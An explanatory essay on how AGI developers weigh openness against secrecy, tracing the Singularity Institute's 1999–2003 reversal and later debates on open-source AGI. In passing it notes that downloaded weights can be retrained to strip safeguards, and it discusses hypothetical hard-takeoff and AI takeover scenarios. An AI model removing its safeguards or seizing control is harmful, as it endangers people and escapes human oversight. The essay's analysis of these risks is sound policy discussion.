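# Why AGI projects moved from openness to secrecy, and what the record shows

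## What AI developers can disclose, and the reasons given for holding back

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Organisations that try to build it have to decide how much of their work to share. Several began by promising open code, open research or both, and later became more secretive. One of them is OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which still has "open" in its name. Others have become more open over time. Those that became more secretive have usually given safety as the reason, while critics have often suspected a financial motive, and it can be hard for outsiders to tell which it is.

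### What there is to disclose

The word "open" causes some of the confusion because it covers several separate decisions about what to publish. One is whether to release a modern AI model's weights, the very large set of numbers that software adjusts during training until the model does well on its examples. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it.

| What the developer publishes | What outsiders can then do |
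|---|---|
| Papers | Learn the method, though rebuilding the system still takes skill and trial and error |
| Code | Rerun or adapt the developer's programs |
| Training data | Look for bias, private material, or test questions that slipped into training |
| Weights | Run the model, adapt it, or strip out its safeguards |
| Safety methods | Apply the same protections, or look for holes in them |
| Test results | Compare the developer's claims with how the model behaves |
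| Capabilities | Prepare for what the system can do |
| Goals and plans | Object, or offer to cooperate, before the system exists |

Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, divided what AI developers can disclose into technical information (papers, data, code) and strategic information (goals, forecasts, who sits on the ethics board), and argued that openness can't be placed on a single scale. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, likewise treats openness as having several dimensions, each a matter of degree. Krakovna also suggested that a developer might publish the code that specifies an AGI's goals but withhold the code that makes it good at achieving them, so that outsiders could judge the goals without being able to build the system.

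Anthropic, the company that sells the AI model Claude, discloses some things about it and withholds others. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) lists Claude as fully closed, so outsiders get neither the weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, nor the training code and data. Yet Anthropic publishes system cards, which report its tests of each model. It also publishes *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how it wants Claude to behave, under a licence that lets anyone copy and reuse it.

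The Chinese developer Z.ai made nearly the opposite choice with its model GLM-5. Anyone may download the weights, but the company did not disclose its training data or method, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*. Which of the two companies is more open depends on which information one is asking about.

### Open weights, open source and closed models

GLM-5 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights, though its data and training method stay private. People often loosely call such models "open source". In ordinary software, source code is what programmers write and edit, and an outsider can use it to study and rebuild the program. Weights are the result of training, and they don't show what went into it. So the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires an open-source AI release to include the weights, the training code,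 and either the training data or a detailed account of it. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) notes that people still disagree about whether a detailed account is enough.

Few prominent releases get that far. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at 16 notable open releases and found none that supplied the data information the definition requires. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, scored 41 entries (single models, or variants documented together) on 24 items about training. The 27 open-weight entries scored between 1 and 10, and none gave access to training code. The 14 open-source entries scored between 14 and 18, partly because access to code and data counted both in classifying entries as open-source and in scoring them. Newer models were often less well documented than older ones, scoring lower in 11 of 24 comparisons of neighbouring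 releases in a family and higher in 6. Full disclosure is still possible, as the developers of the Swiss model *Apertus 1.5* (2026) showed by releasing its weights and training code and identifying every dataset, all of them public.

A company that releases its model weights may still disclose little else. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose, on a scale of 0 to 100. The five open-weight developers did better as a group than the eight closed ones, but DeepSeek and Alibaba, which release weights, scored 32 and 26 against an average of 41. Writer, a company that keeps its weights private, scored highly.

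A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through its developer's service, or not at all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes models that no outsider can use, models available through an app, models that other companies' software can query, and models that customers can train further through the developer's service. A developer that runs the service can watch for abuse and cut people off. Structured access means deliberately using that control to let people use a model under set conditions, with the developer able to monitor use and withdraw access. Staged release means publishing a model in steps, starting with smaller or safer versions, while watching for harm.

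A developer can open a closed model later, but nobody can recall weights once people have copied them. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) count this irreversibility among the defining features of open-weight risk. Some of them work at Z.ai, which itself releases weights. Because a release cannot be undone, a developer in doubt has reason to wait, but if the benefits of openness are real, waiting delays them.

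### Reasons for closing, and what should follow if they are right

Developers who withhold research for safety reasons have offered three main arguments. The first is that if a leading developer publishes its methods, rivals catch up, and a leader with close competitors cannot pause for safety work without risking its lead. "Race dynamics" is the usual name for this pressure to cut safety work to finish first.

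The safety argument for secrecy depends on two conditions, and either can fail. First, secrecy has to slow rivals down, and it does little if they reach the same result independently a few months later or hire people who know the methods. Second, the developer has to use the time it gains for safety work. If it uses its lead to release the next model sooner, it is still racing.

Another argument for holding back is that disclosure can create an information hazard, which is a risk of harm from the spread of true information, such as a working recipe for a pathogen. A capable model can pose the same problem, since people who download it can retrain it to comply with requests it used to refuse. A new example came in autumn 2026. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Anthropic published a report calling Z.ai's GLM-5.3 a major cyberattack risk because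 anyone can download and modify it. If the hazard argument is right, release should lead to harm that withholding would have delayed.

The second condition is the difficult one, and *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) builds a framework around it. The paper uses the term "marginal risk" for the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with closed models or older tools such as web search. A fraudulent email written with an open model adds little if the fraudster could already have written it just as well. The paper reviews seven kinds of misuse and finds that past studies mostly had not measured marginal risk. This finding is a criticism of the studies' methods, and it concerns much weaker models than those of 2026, so it is little guide to how dangerous a release is now.

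Judging each release by its marginal risk can also mislead, because small increases can accumulate, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns. In a hypothetical case, each of ten releases raises the risk of some attack by 5 percent over the release before. Each increase looks tolerable, but together they raise the risk by 63 percent. A year without reported misuse after a release is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because developers cannot see what people do with downloaded weights or trace misuse back to them, as Tse and colleagues point out.

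A developer may also hold back because it does not yet know what it has built. Krakovna argued that releasing all the code needed to run an AGI before extensive testing would be extremely unsafe, since anyone with enough computing power could run it and shutting it down would be difficult. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* argues that some nearer-term models should not be open-sourced, "at least not initially." Testing before release is a reason for a temporary delay. If it is the real reason, the developer should spend the delay on tests and be prepared to postpone or cancel the release depending on the results. Once the results come back clean, the developer should publish or have some other reason not to.

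How much this matters depends on how fast AI improves. Some early AGI researchers hoped to write a seed AI, a program that starts below human level and improves its own design. This raised the possibility of a hard takeoff, in which AI goes from below human level to far above it too fast for others to react. In a hard takeoff, a lead of a few weeks might be decisive, and developers would have no chance to learn from a bad release. If progress is slower, they can publish a system, watch what happens and correct mistakes before the next one. Evidence from slower progress therefore bears only indirectly on a hard takeoff.

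A company can have a commercial reason to withhold its model weights, whatever it believes about safety. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and a company that releases its weights for free gives its customers a cheaper alternative to its own service. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that open models threaten the closed labs' business of charging a premium for "higher intelligence". David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, accused those labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open competition. Anthropic replied that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good, according to Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI*.

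If commercial interests explain the secrecy, we would expect developers to become secretive around the time they have something to sell, withhold what a competitor could use, and keep publishing what doesn't hurt their business. But commercial interests don't always favour secrecy. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, can release its model weights and still sell access and subscriptions, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explains in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. An open release therefore doesn't prove that a developer is motivated by the public good.

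The awkward part is that the most capable models tend to be both the most dangerous and the most valuable. Safety and commerce give the same advice about them, and a closed frontier model therefore says little about which one decided the matter. The odd cases are more informative. When a developer withholds something harmless but valuable, the hazard argument explains little; when it gives up sales to withhold something dangerous, commerce explains little. Some of the gaps that Islam and Zaman found look like the harmless sort. Only 2 of their 27 open-weight entries met the requirement on disclosing which languages the training text was in, and it is hard to see what hazard remains in that once the weights are public. (Developers may have other motives for silence about data, fear of copyright claims among them.)

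### What advocates of openness claim

Supporters of openness also make a safety case. Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta were among the backers of a July 2026 open letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership" (reprinted in Gibson 2026, *Tech leaders clash over open source AI*). The signatories argue that many teams can find and repair flaws in open models, that competition keeps the gains from AI out of a few hands, and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They concede that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace.

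If public scrutiny does help find errors, outsiders should find serious faults in open systems that the developers missed, and find them sooner than in comparable closed systems. Once a fault is found, the operator of a closed model can correct it for every user at once, while people who have downloaded an open model's weights may never install the fix.

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power, *Media Monitor* reports. If she is right, releases should let more organisations adapt and run strong models, and leave fewer dependent on a handful of suppliers. But Tse and colleagues observe that serving and retraining the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which they think mostly limits misuse of those models to well-resourced actors. The same barrier should mostly limit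 the benefits to those actors too.

Another argument for disclosure is that it lets outsiders verify what a developer says about its system. Kapoor and colleagues caution that access to a model's weights makes some checks possible but does not guarantee that anyone carries them out, and that other checks need the training data. The Open Source Initiative gives the example of Olmo, a language model from the research institute Ai2. Because researchers had its full training data and saved intermediate versions, they could add new information to the data and watch how the model memorised and forgot it. If the verification argument is right, outsiders should sometimes catch open developers in a false claim, while closed developers' errors should come out late, through leaks or accidents, unless those developers let inspectors in.

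### Stated reasons and famous cases

Developers' stated reasons do not prove their motives. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) noted that most corporate projects did not list profit among their goals, but that it may be a goal anyway. The same caution applies to advocates of openness, some of whom sell the chips and cloud services that open models run on. But a self-interested argument can still be correct, and a company can sincerely fear a release that would also cost it money. It is easier to establish what developers did after becoming less open, and what happened to everyone else, than what developers privately believed.

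Well-known cases may also be atypical. Fitzgerald and colleagues counted 72 active AGI projects in 37 countries, using a broad definition of AGI that does not require human-level ability. About half published open-source code. In *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Baum (2017) had counted 45 projects and found that most did. But Fitzgerald and colleagues had searched more widely and included projects that Baum had missed. After allowing for that, they found little change in openness between 2017 and 2020.

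OpenAI and DeepMind were among the four largest projects in the 2020 survey, and the largest project had over 100 times the staff of the smallest. A large project's decision to stop sharing its work, made with investors and competitors watching, may have little in common with a small group's decision about whether to release its code. The surveys relied entirely on public information, so they would have missed any project that kept its existence secret. The true share of open projects could therefore be lower than the surveys indicate.

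## The Singularity Institute drops its open-source plan, 1999–2003

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an American non-profit renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, was a small project that started open and later became closed. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. He had published a plan for building AI in the open that January, and by September he had dropped it. The reasons he gave at the time were not about safety, although MIRI later kept its research private on safety grounds under a 2018 nondisclosure policy.

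### An AI built by volunteers

Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, described how to reach what he called the Singularity, the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He was 20 when he posted the plan to three mailing lists on 1 January 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. He dated the idea to the early hours of 28 April 1999, when he saw how a programming language he was designing could lead to an AI that could rewrite itself.

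The language, called Flare, would store programs in a format that other software could easily read, annotate and change. The plan also included Aicore, a general AI framework into which programmers could plug modules for particular subjects, such as cash-flow analysis. Under the plan, companies would adopt both because they made software cheaper to write and debug, and an industry would grow up around them, as one had around the free operating system Linux. The industry's improvements would then feed into a self-improving seed AI, which was the plan's main goal.

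Yudkowsky hoped to have a substantial number of users in about four years and the seed AI six years after that, in 2010. He would have preferred 2005 but called it "a touch unrealistic". So far he had half a megabyte of notes on Flare but no final design, and the first version of Aicore was "simply an idea". He guessed that $100,000 would be enough to start, with one developer working on Flare and himself on Aicore.

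Yudkowsky was in a hurry because of nanotechnology, the building of machines molecule by molecule. He thought weapons made this way could kill everyone on Earth. He judged the technology at least as likely as not to arrive by 2010, and he expected AI in about 2020 if nobody sped it up. By his reasoning, AI had to arrive roughly ten years sooner, and he did not think humanity could be choosy about which kind of Singularity it got.

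Yudkowsky wanted AI to arrive before another technology did, so anyone who sped up AI was helping him. In a race between AI developers, by contrast, publishing helps rivals catch up.

Yudkowsky also thought he could not build the AI alone. He argued that earlier AI researchers had looked for a few simple principles of thought because their computers couldn't have run anything more complicated. A real mind would take more original programming than any one project could afford. If the project were open, a good enough idea would attract programmers to try it for free, where a closed project would have to pay them. Volunteers would also find bugs and contribute their own designs. This was part of why he decided against raising venture capital. An investor would probably insist on owning the architecture, and he would end up with ten paid developers instead of one paid developer and a thousand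 volunteers.

The arithmetic only works if a thousand volunteers can be useful. Aicore's modules were supposed to make this possible, since someone who knew chemistry could write a chemistry module without understanding the whole mind. Yudkowsky changed his view on this within 18 months.

### Protection against capture

Openness was also meant to stop anyone from taking over the project. A software company might add its own features to Flare and lock customers into its version. Yudkowsky argued that "an open architecture lets you grab it back." He wanted Flare to be so modular that the project could absorb any such addition as an optional library.

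Patents worried him more. A US patent lasts 20 years, so if a company patented an algorithm that every mind needs, the patent would outlast his deadline. He proposed a licence he called "patentleft", which extended copyleft, the use of copyright to keep modified versions of free software free. Anyone who developed a module that used Aicore's programming interface, linked to its libraries or ran on it would automatically give every open-source project the right to use any patent on that module. Companies could still sell their modules and keep the source code secret, as long as the project was free to reinvent what was in them.

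The licence could not bind a patent holder who had never used Aicore. For that case, Yudkowsky proposed that anonymous programmers overseas write the infringing modules, which users' computers would then download. He was not sure how well this would hold up in court, and he noted that the users might still be liable.

He also wanted protection from the Institute's own future directors. In what he called his nightmare scenario, the seed AI is ready to run and a board of wealthy donors becomes afraid to run it, or demands changes to the design. If the code were open, the engineers could take it and start again elsewhere. He wrote that secrecy "usually serves nobody but the people holding the secret", and he wanted the Institute to publish its accounts and staff salaries as well.

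All of these dangers come from people who might obstruct or own the project. Yudkowsky also briefly considered what might happen if somebody copied his ideas. He was holding back some details of Flare because a bad imitation could spoil its launch. He did not worry about imitations of the AI, because he thought that anyone bright enough to build part of Aicore without his help would be bright enough to decide sensibly what to do with it. That is a large assumption, since someone could easily be good at building AI and bad at judging its effects. The hazard argument for secrecy depends on there being such people.

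The plan also included some secrecy from the start. Yudkowsky had once meant to run the final program over the internet on many people's computers, but he gave up that idea largely because he expected the public or the government to try to stop it. Instead, the Institute would keep the source code open but quietly rent a supercomputer for the final run.

### The reversal of 2000

The Institute was founded on 27 July 2000. On 1 September, according to Timelines, Yudkowsky marked large parts of the plan as obsolete. The surviving copy, which he last modified on 25 April 2001, opens with a note explaining the change. Yudkowsky wrote there that the Institute did not currently plan to develop its AI by an open-source method, and that the AI industry might turn out to be unnecessary. A private research team would design the seed AI in three stages.

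Yudkowsky attributed the change mostly to a better understanding of seed AI, which he had set out in *Coding a Transhuman AI 2*, a long design document that first appeared in May 2000. He now thought that building a seed AI might take fewer resources than he had expected, which removed the main argument for openness.

The note mentions no danger from sharing code. Yudkowsky wrote that the old strategies would still be a valid fallback if seed AI proved harder than expected. He is unlikely to have kept open-source development as a fallback if he privately thought that sharing AI code was dangerous.

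Not everyone around the Institute agreed with the change. In April 2001, people were debating an open-source seed AI on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI and similar subjects. Arctic Fox (2001), in the thread "Making HAL Your Pal", quoted a message from Adrian Tymes to Yudkowsky. Tymes said that, in his experience with complex systems, publishing notes detailed enough for others to build from was a practical prerequisite for building the system. Replying to Tymes's questions about Flare in the same thread, the Institute's co-founder Brian Atkins (2001) wrote that Flare was now "not absolutely necessary", that the team expected to start coding its AI late that year in an existing language, Python, and that many of the older planning documents were out of date.

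The fullest explanation came that July. A list member asked why the Institute had no project on SourceForge, a website where volunteers worked on open-source software together. He asked whether ten or twenty part-time helpers could damage the mission in any way, and whether open-sourcing the work would be a bad thing from the Institute's point of view. It would be hard to design a better invitation to bring up safety. Yudkowsky (2001), replying on 12 July under the subject line "question for the singularity institute people", gave three reasons against open-sourcing the AI, all of them practical:

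- Open source works best when people already understand what they are building. Linux, for example, was not the first system of its kind.
- Volunteers need running code that does something interesting, and a general intelligence might need a great deal of programming before it did anything at all.
- A loosely coordinated crowd can write some kinds of software, but an AI would probably need a very tightly knit team, above all in the early phases.

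In a follow-up message, Yudkowsky allowed that a part-time volunteer might take on a clearly separable piece of what he called "a closed-source project", but said that everyone working on the AI itself would need to understand it deeply. That requirement departed from his earlier plan, in which the modules made such understanding unnecessary for most contributors.

The second reason is easy to believe, because few volunteers would have spent their evenings on the Institute's first milestones for the seed AI. Yudkowsky (2001) listed them that August in *Milestones for GISAI*, a message to SL4. The parts had to work in isolation, and then work together to produce a single thought that the programmers had choreographed in advance.

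In explaining how he changed his mind, Yudkowsky said he had learned the limits of open source from reading Eric S. Raymond, a programmer known for his essays on how open-source projects succeed. But he had already cited those essays at length in the plan to support openness, and had accepted there that volunteers need something they can run. Although Raymond's advice hadn't changed since then, Yudkowsky now pictured the AI as a mind that couldn't be divided into modules, which made it poorly suited to volunteer work.

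His two explanations, the smaller task and the need for a close team, are compatible, and both are about getting the work done. The Institute's later publications make it unlikely that he also had a safety reason he kept to himself. In May 2001 it released *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, a short book on how to begin building such a system. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), written for a collection of papers on AGI, broke general intelligence down into its working parts. A developer afraid of helping reckless competitors would have withheld these two works first, since they were far more advanced than any code the Institute had.

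Commercial motives don't explain the decision any better. The Institute was a charity with nothing to sell, and it still made its most ordinary product, Flare, open source. It launched Flare on 23 July 2001, 11 days after the message about SourceForge, and cancelled it in 2003.

Under the original plan, engineers who fell out with the board could leave with the code. In a private project, they have no such right unless their contracts grant it. Yudkowsky's note did not address this drawback of making the AI project private.

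### From speed to safety

The Institute first aimed to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because Yudkowsky believed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. A sufficiently intelligent machine, he thought, would work out what was right and do it. This belief helps explain why, in his nightmare scenario, the people demanding built-in rules for the AI are the ones putting the project at risk. He still planned some precautions in the AI's goals, mostly for the later versions of Aicore.

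Yudkowsky gave up the belief gradually, partly while the project was closing. In September 2000, the month he marked the plan obsolete, he wrote in a mailing-list thread titled "Eugene's nuclear threat" that he was not keen on trusting the competence of whoever built the first AI. He thought he could do only two things about it: write up what he knew about Friendly AI (the Institute's term for an AI whose goals stay good for people as it improves itself) and try to be first.

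This message is the best evidence for a safety motive behind the closure. Someone who distrusts his competitors and wants to beat them has a reason to keep his methods secret. But Yudkowsky did not draw that conclusion in the message, and his first remedy was to publish.

In April 2001, Yudkowsky circulated a draft of his work on Friendly AI for open commentary before its official launch. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, carried an announcement from him under the title *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. In it, he wrote that the Singularity Institute was starting to "evangelize Friendly AI" to other AI projects.

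*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* was published in finished form on 15 June 2001. In it, Yudkowsky (2001) argued that AIs might improve far past the human level, and very quickly by human standards. He concluded that a design could not depend on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because either safeguard would eventually fail. He discussed a sceptic's example in which an AI, told to solve a mathematical problem, turns the whole solar system into computing hardware and wipes out humanity in the process. He hoped that an AI able to grasp the complexity of human judgement would avoid such mistakes, but wrote that the harm could be "arbitrarily large" if the attempt failed, and that "the future of humanity" was at stake.

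The text already contains most of a safety argument against openness, but not the conclusion that designers should keep their work from others. Yudkowsky instead asked academics and futurists for comments.

In his 2008 essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky explained that he had given the danger little weight because he thought the Singularity would be too smart to go wrong. Even after he accepted Friendly AI as something to consider, he didn't feel that failure was a real possibility, and he compared himself to a teenager who won't wear a seat belt. A commenter on the essay dated the change in his attitude to late 2002. The Institute made the safety problem its main concern around 2003.

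The Institute's priorities changed at that date, but its formal statements don't show the change clearly. Timelines gives the mission on the Institute's tax forms from 2000 to 2006 as creating "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The Institute didn't change the wording until 2007, when the mission became developing "safe, stable" AGI.

### When danger became a reason for secrecy

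Yudkowsky's change of mind about morality matters to openness because it changes the expected result of a leak. A stranger who copies an AGI design and finishes first helps everyone if all sufficiently intelligent AIs turn out good, but may kill everyone if an AI's goals depend on how carefully someone designs them. The case for keeping designs secret therefore depended on the view Yudkowsky reached between 2000 and 2003, and the Institute had closed its project before he fully held it.

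*The Plan to Singularity* does give danger as a reason for silence, but only about descriptions of misuse. Yudkowsky thought that a future in which AI was everywhere might be nearly as bad as nanotechnology, and he declined to list the ways it could go wrong, "especially in public fora". This small information-hazard argument dates from January 2000, or April 2001 at the latest if he added the passage in revision. In the same document, he still proposed giving away the AI's code.

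A broader discussion began on the Extropians mailing list in August 2003, under the subject line "Is this safe/prudent ?". One contributor asked how people who believed in seed AI should behave while politicians and the public were ignoring it. As long as that lasted, the contributor reasoned, there would be no government crash programmes or raids by the security services, so perhaps believers shouldn't try to convince anyone. The worry here was about attracting attention, and the contributor even listed "a popular open source initiative" among the ways to organise a large seed AI project, along with the Singularity Institute and, perhaps as a joke, "selling out to North Korea".

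Neither text is a statement by the Institute that it keeps its AI work secret because others might misuse it. SL4's archive is large, and somebody may have made that argument there before 2003. But Yudkowsky and Atkins did not include it in their explanations in 2000 and 2001, when people were asking them about this decision.

In this first case, the Institute dropped its open-source plan before it made the safety argument for closure. It would be unfair to conclude that the later argument was an excuse, since people can adopt a policy for one reason and afterwards find a better one. In 2008, some five years after its turn to safety, the Institute helped to fund OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, which suggests that its leaders weren't using safety as a cover for secrecy.

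The Institute also had only a handful of people and hardly any code. Dropping its open-source plan therefore withheld very little, and nobody can tell from this case whether secrecy made the world safer.

The change in what people worried about is easier to see. One of Yudkowsky's models for Aicore was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had done well at tasks from game-playing to chip design. In 2000 Yudkowsky regretted that its source code wasn't available, because a thousand programmers would otherwise have been playing with it, and he wanted to match its abilities in open-source code. In 2009 users of LessWrong, the discussion site he had founded that year, discussed the same idea in a thread called *Let's reimplement EURISKO*. By then they were arguing about whether obscurity was the only way to keep a promising AGI design from becoming a dangerous one. One user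 thought obscurity was no solution, and that it was better for "the good guys" to know as much as the bad ones.

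## The argument over open-source AGI, 2003–2014

The Singularity Institute helped fund some open development even while it was moving away from that approach. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had been building an AGI system privately at his company, Novamente, became the Institute's director of research in early 2007. The next year, his team released code from that system as the basis of OpenCog, with money from the Institute.

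The partnership didn't last. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) wrote that the Institute had co-founded OpenCog but now preferred closed approaches to building AGI. Goertzel and the Institute both took seriously the possibility that AGI could wipe out humanity, but they drew opposite conclusions about whether to share code.

Cycorp, the company of Douglas Lenat, who wrote Eurisko, began giving away part of its main product, Cyc, in the early 2000s and stopped in 2017. Cyc is a huge collection of common-sense knowledge that Cycorp's staff wrote out in formal logic, and the free portion was called OpenCyc. The company said that OpenCyc had drifted away from the full system and that people were mistaking it for Cyc itself, which is a concern about the product's reputation rather than about danger.

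### Hibbard's case for publishing the design

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was at least as worried about the owners of advanced AI as about the machines. He expected that once machines could do every job better than people, everyone would be out of work and the machines' owners would become enormously rich. A small group might even use the machines to rule everyone else. In a short 2008 workshop paper, *Open Source AI*, he argued that designers should publish their designs to help prevent this.

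Hibbard began with agents, people who make decisions on behalf of others, as politicians do for voters and executives do for shareholders. Agents can serve themselves at the expense of the people they represent, and the usual protection is to let those people see what the agents are doing. Because superhuman AI would affect everybody, Hibbard argued, its designers and funders are in effect agents for all of humanity. He wanted the law to recognise this, and thought that preventing corruption would then require transparency, including an open-source design.

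The last step is the weak one, because people could monitor a developer's goals, spending and uses of AI without having the code, and the paper doesn't explain why that wouldn't be enough. Hibbard came closer to an explanation in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 reply to a critic of openness, in which he pointed to Volkswagen's use of trade secrecy to misrepresent its emissions software.

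His next argument was that many readers find more errors than a few. Yudkowsky had proposed designing an AI whose friendliness someone could prove would last as the AI changed itself. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, replied that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky answered that he only wanted to prove that its intentions would stay friendly. Hibbard sided with Legg, on the grounds that an AI has to carry out its intentions in the physical world, so a guarantee about intentions needs a guarantee about results. (This is open to dispute, because a program might provably keep trying to do something and still fail.)

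Hibbard's conclusion doesn't depend on who was right. If no proof is possible, the next best thing is to have as many intelligent people as possible look for flaws. If a proof is possible, it may still contain mistakes, which mathematicians are best able to find when the author publishes the proof. Outsiders would also need the program itself to check that it meets the conditions the proof assumes. But publishing a faulty AGI design is riskier than publishing a faulty proof, because people may run the program before anyone has noticed the flaw.

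Hibbard's political argument was that safe AI would need laws, and laws need public support. He thought an open design would reassure people that experts they trusted were part of the process, and would encourage cooperation in the debate. The Institute's long-time leader wanted strict constraints on AI but had expressed contempt for politics, and Hibbard couldn't see how anyone would enforce the constraints without governments. He asked whether the Institute meant to build an AI that took control of the world before governments could react.

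Hibbard accepted that malicious or incompetent people might use an open design to build harmful AI. He answered that benign and competent people would have to build better AI first, and that their AIs would then stop the harmful ones. He thought liberal democracies were likely to build it first, since they led in science, and that an informed public would keep their governments honest.

This plan needs time, and Hibbard thought there would be plenty. He expected AI to improve gradually up to human level, so people would get used to talking computers and household robots and begin a serious political debate. Even after human-level AI arrived, he thought years or decades might pass before an explosive increase in intelligence, because any mind has to learn by interacting with the world. Democratic governments, with far more resources than anyone else, could use that time to win a race based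 on an open design.

Hibbard also drew on his own experience. In 1989 he had released Vis5D, a 3D graphics program, as open source. None of his fears about doing so came true, and its users were more generous than he had expected. He admitted that this evidence was anecdotal. It is also an easy case, because people can't do much harm by misusing graphics software.

### Goertzel and Pitt on trusting a small group

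Goertzel and Pitt were more cautious. They thought an open approach was probably safer, but called this an intuition and said there were reasonable arguments on the other side. They didn't think anyone could guarantee a friendly AGI, so they looked for ways to improve the odds.

They held this view partly because they distrusted self-appointed elites, even well-meaning ones. A secret project can go wrong if somebody subverts its leaders, outsiders seize it by force, or a member defects for money or power or because of a quarrel. A dangerous design may therefore eventually leak even if it isn't published. Like Hibbard, they also thought that public code gets more criticism than closed code.

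They took seriously the danger that terrorists would copy an open project. But they noted that much dangerous technical knowledge was already public and that terrorist groups made little use of it. They thought this was because people in such groups tend to lack the skills to turn public knowledge into working systems, but admitted that nobody could say how far this protection extends.

The argument for openness probably applies less well to software than to textbooks, because someone who copies a finished program gets the engineering along with the knowledge, while a would-be bomb maker with a textbook still has to do the engineering. In 2012 this was a distant concern for OpenCog, whose developers were using the software to control video game characters.

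Several of the nine methods in the paper depend on many participants. Goertzel and Pitt wanted an AGI to learn ethics from a wide range of people over the internet, and to improve itself slowly at first, with a lot of human involvement. They also proposed a community of AGIs with similar ethics, so that if one began to go wrong, the others could correct it. They conceded that this would offer no protection if one member changed its values during a hard takeoff, although the others might respond more easily if they still controlled most of the resources.

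Goertzel and Pitt's final recommendation was to build AGI sooner, because turning the same ideas into a working system would take longer on the slower computers of 2012 than on later ones, giving ethical theory more time to keep up. A supporter of secrecy could reply that publishing the code also shortens the work for a developer who starts later, with faster computers and no interest in ethics. Goertzel and Pitt came close to raising this problem when they discussed an "AGI Nanny", a limited AGI that would police the world until people understood how to build more advanced ones safely. They imagined one team working on the Nanny while another rushed to build a self-improving AGI, with both teams using versions of the same code.

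### The case for secrecy on LessWrong

In the early 2010s, users of LessWrong argued about this danger. One of them objected that source code lets people run the program as well as check it for errors. If a group shares the code of an almost finished AGI, it is no longer the only one deciding whether the AGI is safe to launch. Many others can decide for themselves, perhaps after changing the AI's goals, and the hastiest of them launches first.

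Suppose, hypothetically, that each group with the code has a 5 percent chance of launching it too early. If 20 groups decide independently, the chance that at least one launches too early is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Real groups wouldn't decide independently, since they would hear the same warnings and could talk to one another. But in a hard takeoff, one early launch is enough to cause disaster, so persuading nineteen groups to wait doesn't help if the twentieth goes ahead.

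Tim Tyler, a regular commenter who favoured openness, replied that the main thing to avoid was one organisation with dubious values getting far ahead of everyone else, and that secrecy made this more likely. He said there would be a race whether or not people shared their code. Like Yudkowsky in 2000, he valued the freedom to take the code and start a separate project. The developers of the office software OpenOffice had recently done this, starting LibreOffice after they came to distrust OpenOffice's owner, Oracle.

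His critic answered that a better copy of the program doesn't protect anyone from an unethical AI that is already running. Tyler disagreed because he thought people with capable AI of their own could anticipate attacks and build defences, while people who depended on someone else's secret system couldn't.

The critic also argued that sharing would keep power balanced only under four conditions, and gave a probability for each:

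| Condition | Critic's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI never makes a sudden leap in ability | 0.4 |
| No bad organisation combines shared code with secret improvements | 0.2 |
| Competing AIs stay in balance at every stage of their development | 0.05 |
| Nobody can make an AI more powerful by settling for less stable goals | 0.5 |

Multiplying these estimates gives one chance in 500. That is only right if the conditions are independent or each estimate already takes the others into account. A stable balance is surely more likely without a sudden leap, for instance. Tyler disagreed about more than the numbers. He too expected AI to speed up its own development, and he was even surer than his critic that some organisations would keep secrets. But he was only claiming that sharing would make the balance of power more even than secrecy would, which doesn't require all four conditions to hold.

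Another exchange concerned whether sharing favours careless groups, which could use what careful groups publish while keeping their own ideas secret. Tyler answered that sharing means giving something up, so it is a credible way for well-intentioned groups to recognise one another. They could then form a large network and help each other, while denying technical support to any group that took code without giving any back. This works if the network's combined effort is worth more than what outsiders take from it. That is often true of ordinary software, but in a hard takeoff a single copy might give an outsider all the advantage it needed.

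The two sides also feared different people. One user was less afraid of villains than of well-meaning developers who make mistakes, because a villain might only want to rule the Earth for a while, whereas a well-meaning developer might set the goals of an AI that reshapes the universe. Tyler was more worried about someone else owning an AI that worked exactly as they intended. Each extra group with the code adds another chance of an accident but also a check on the other groups, so whether sharing it makes people safer depends on whether accidents or domination are the main danger.

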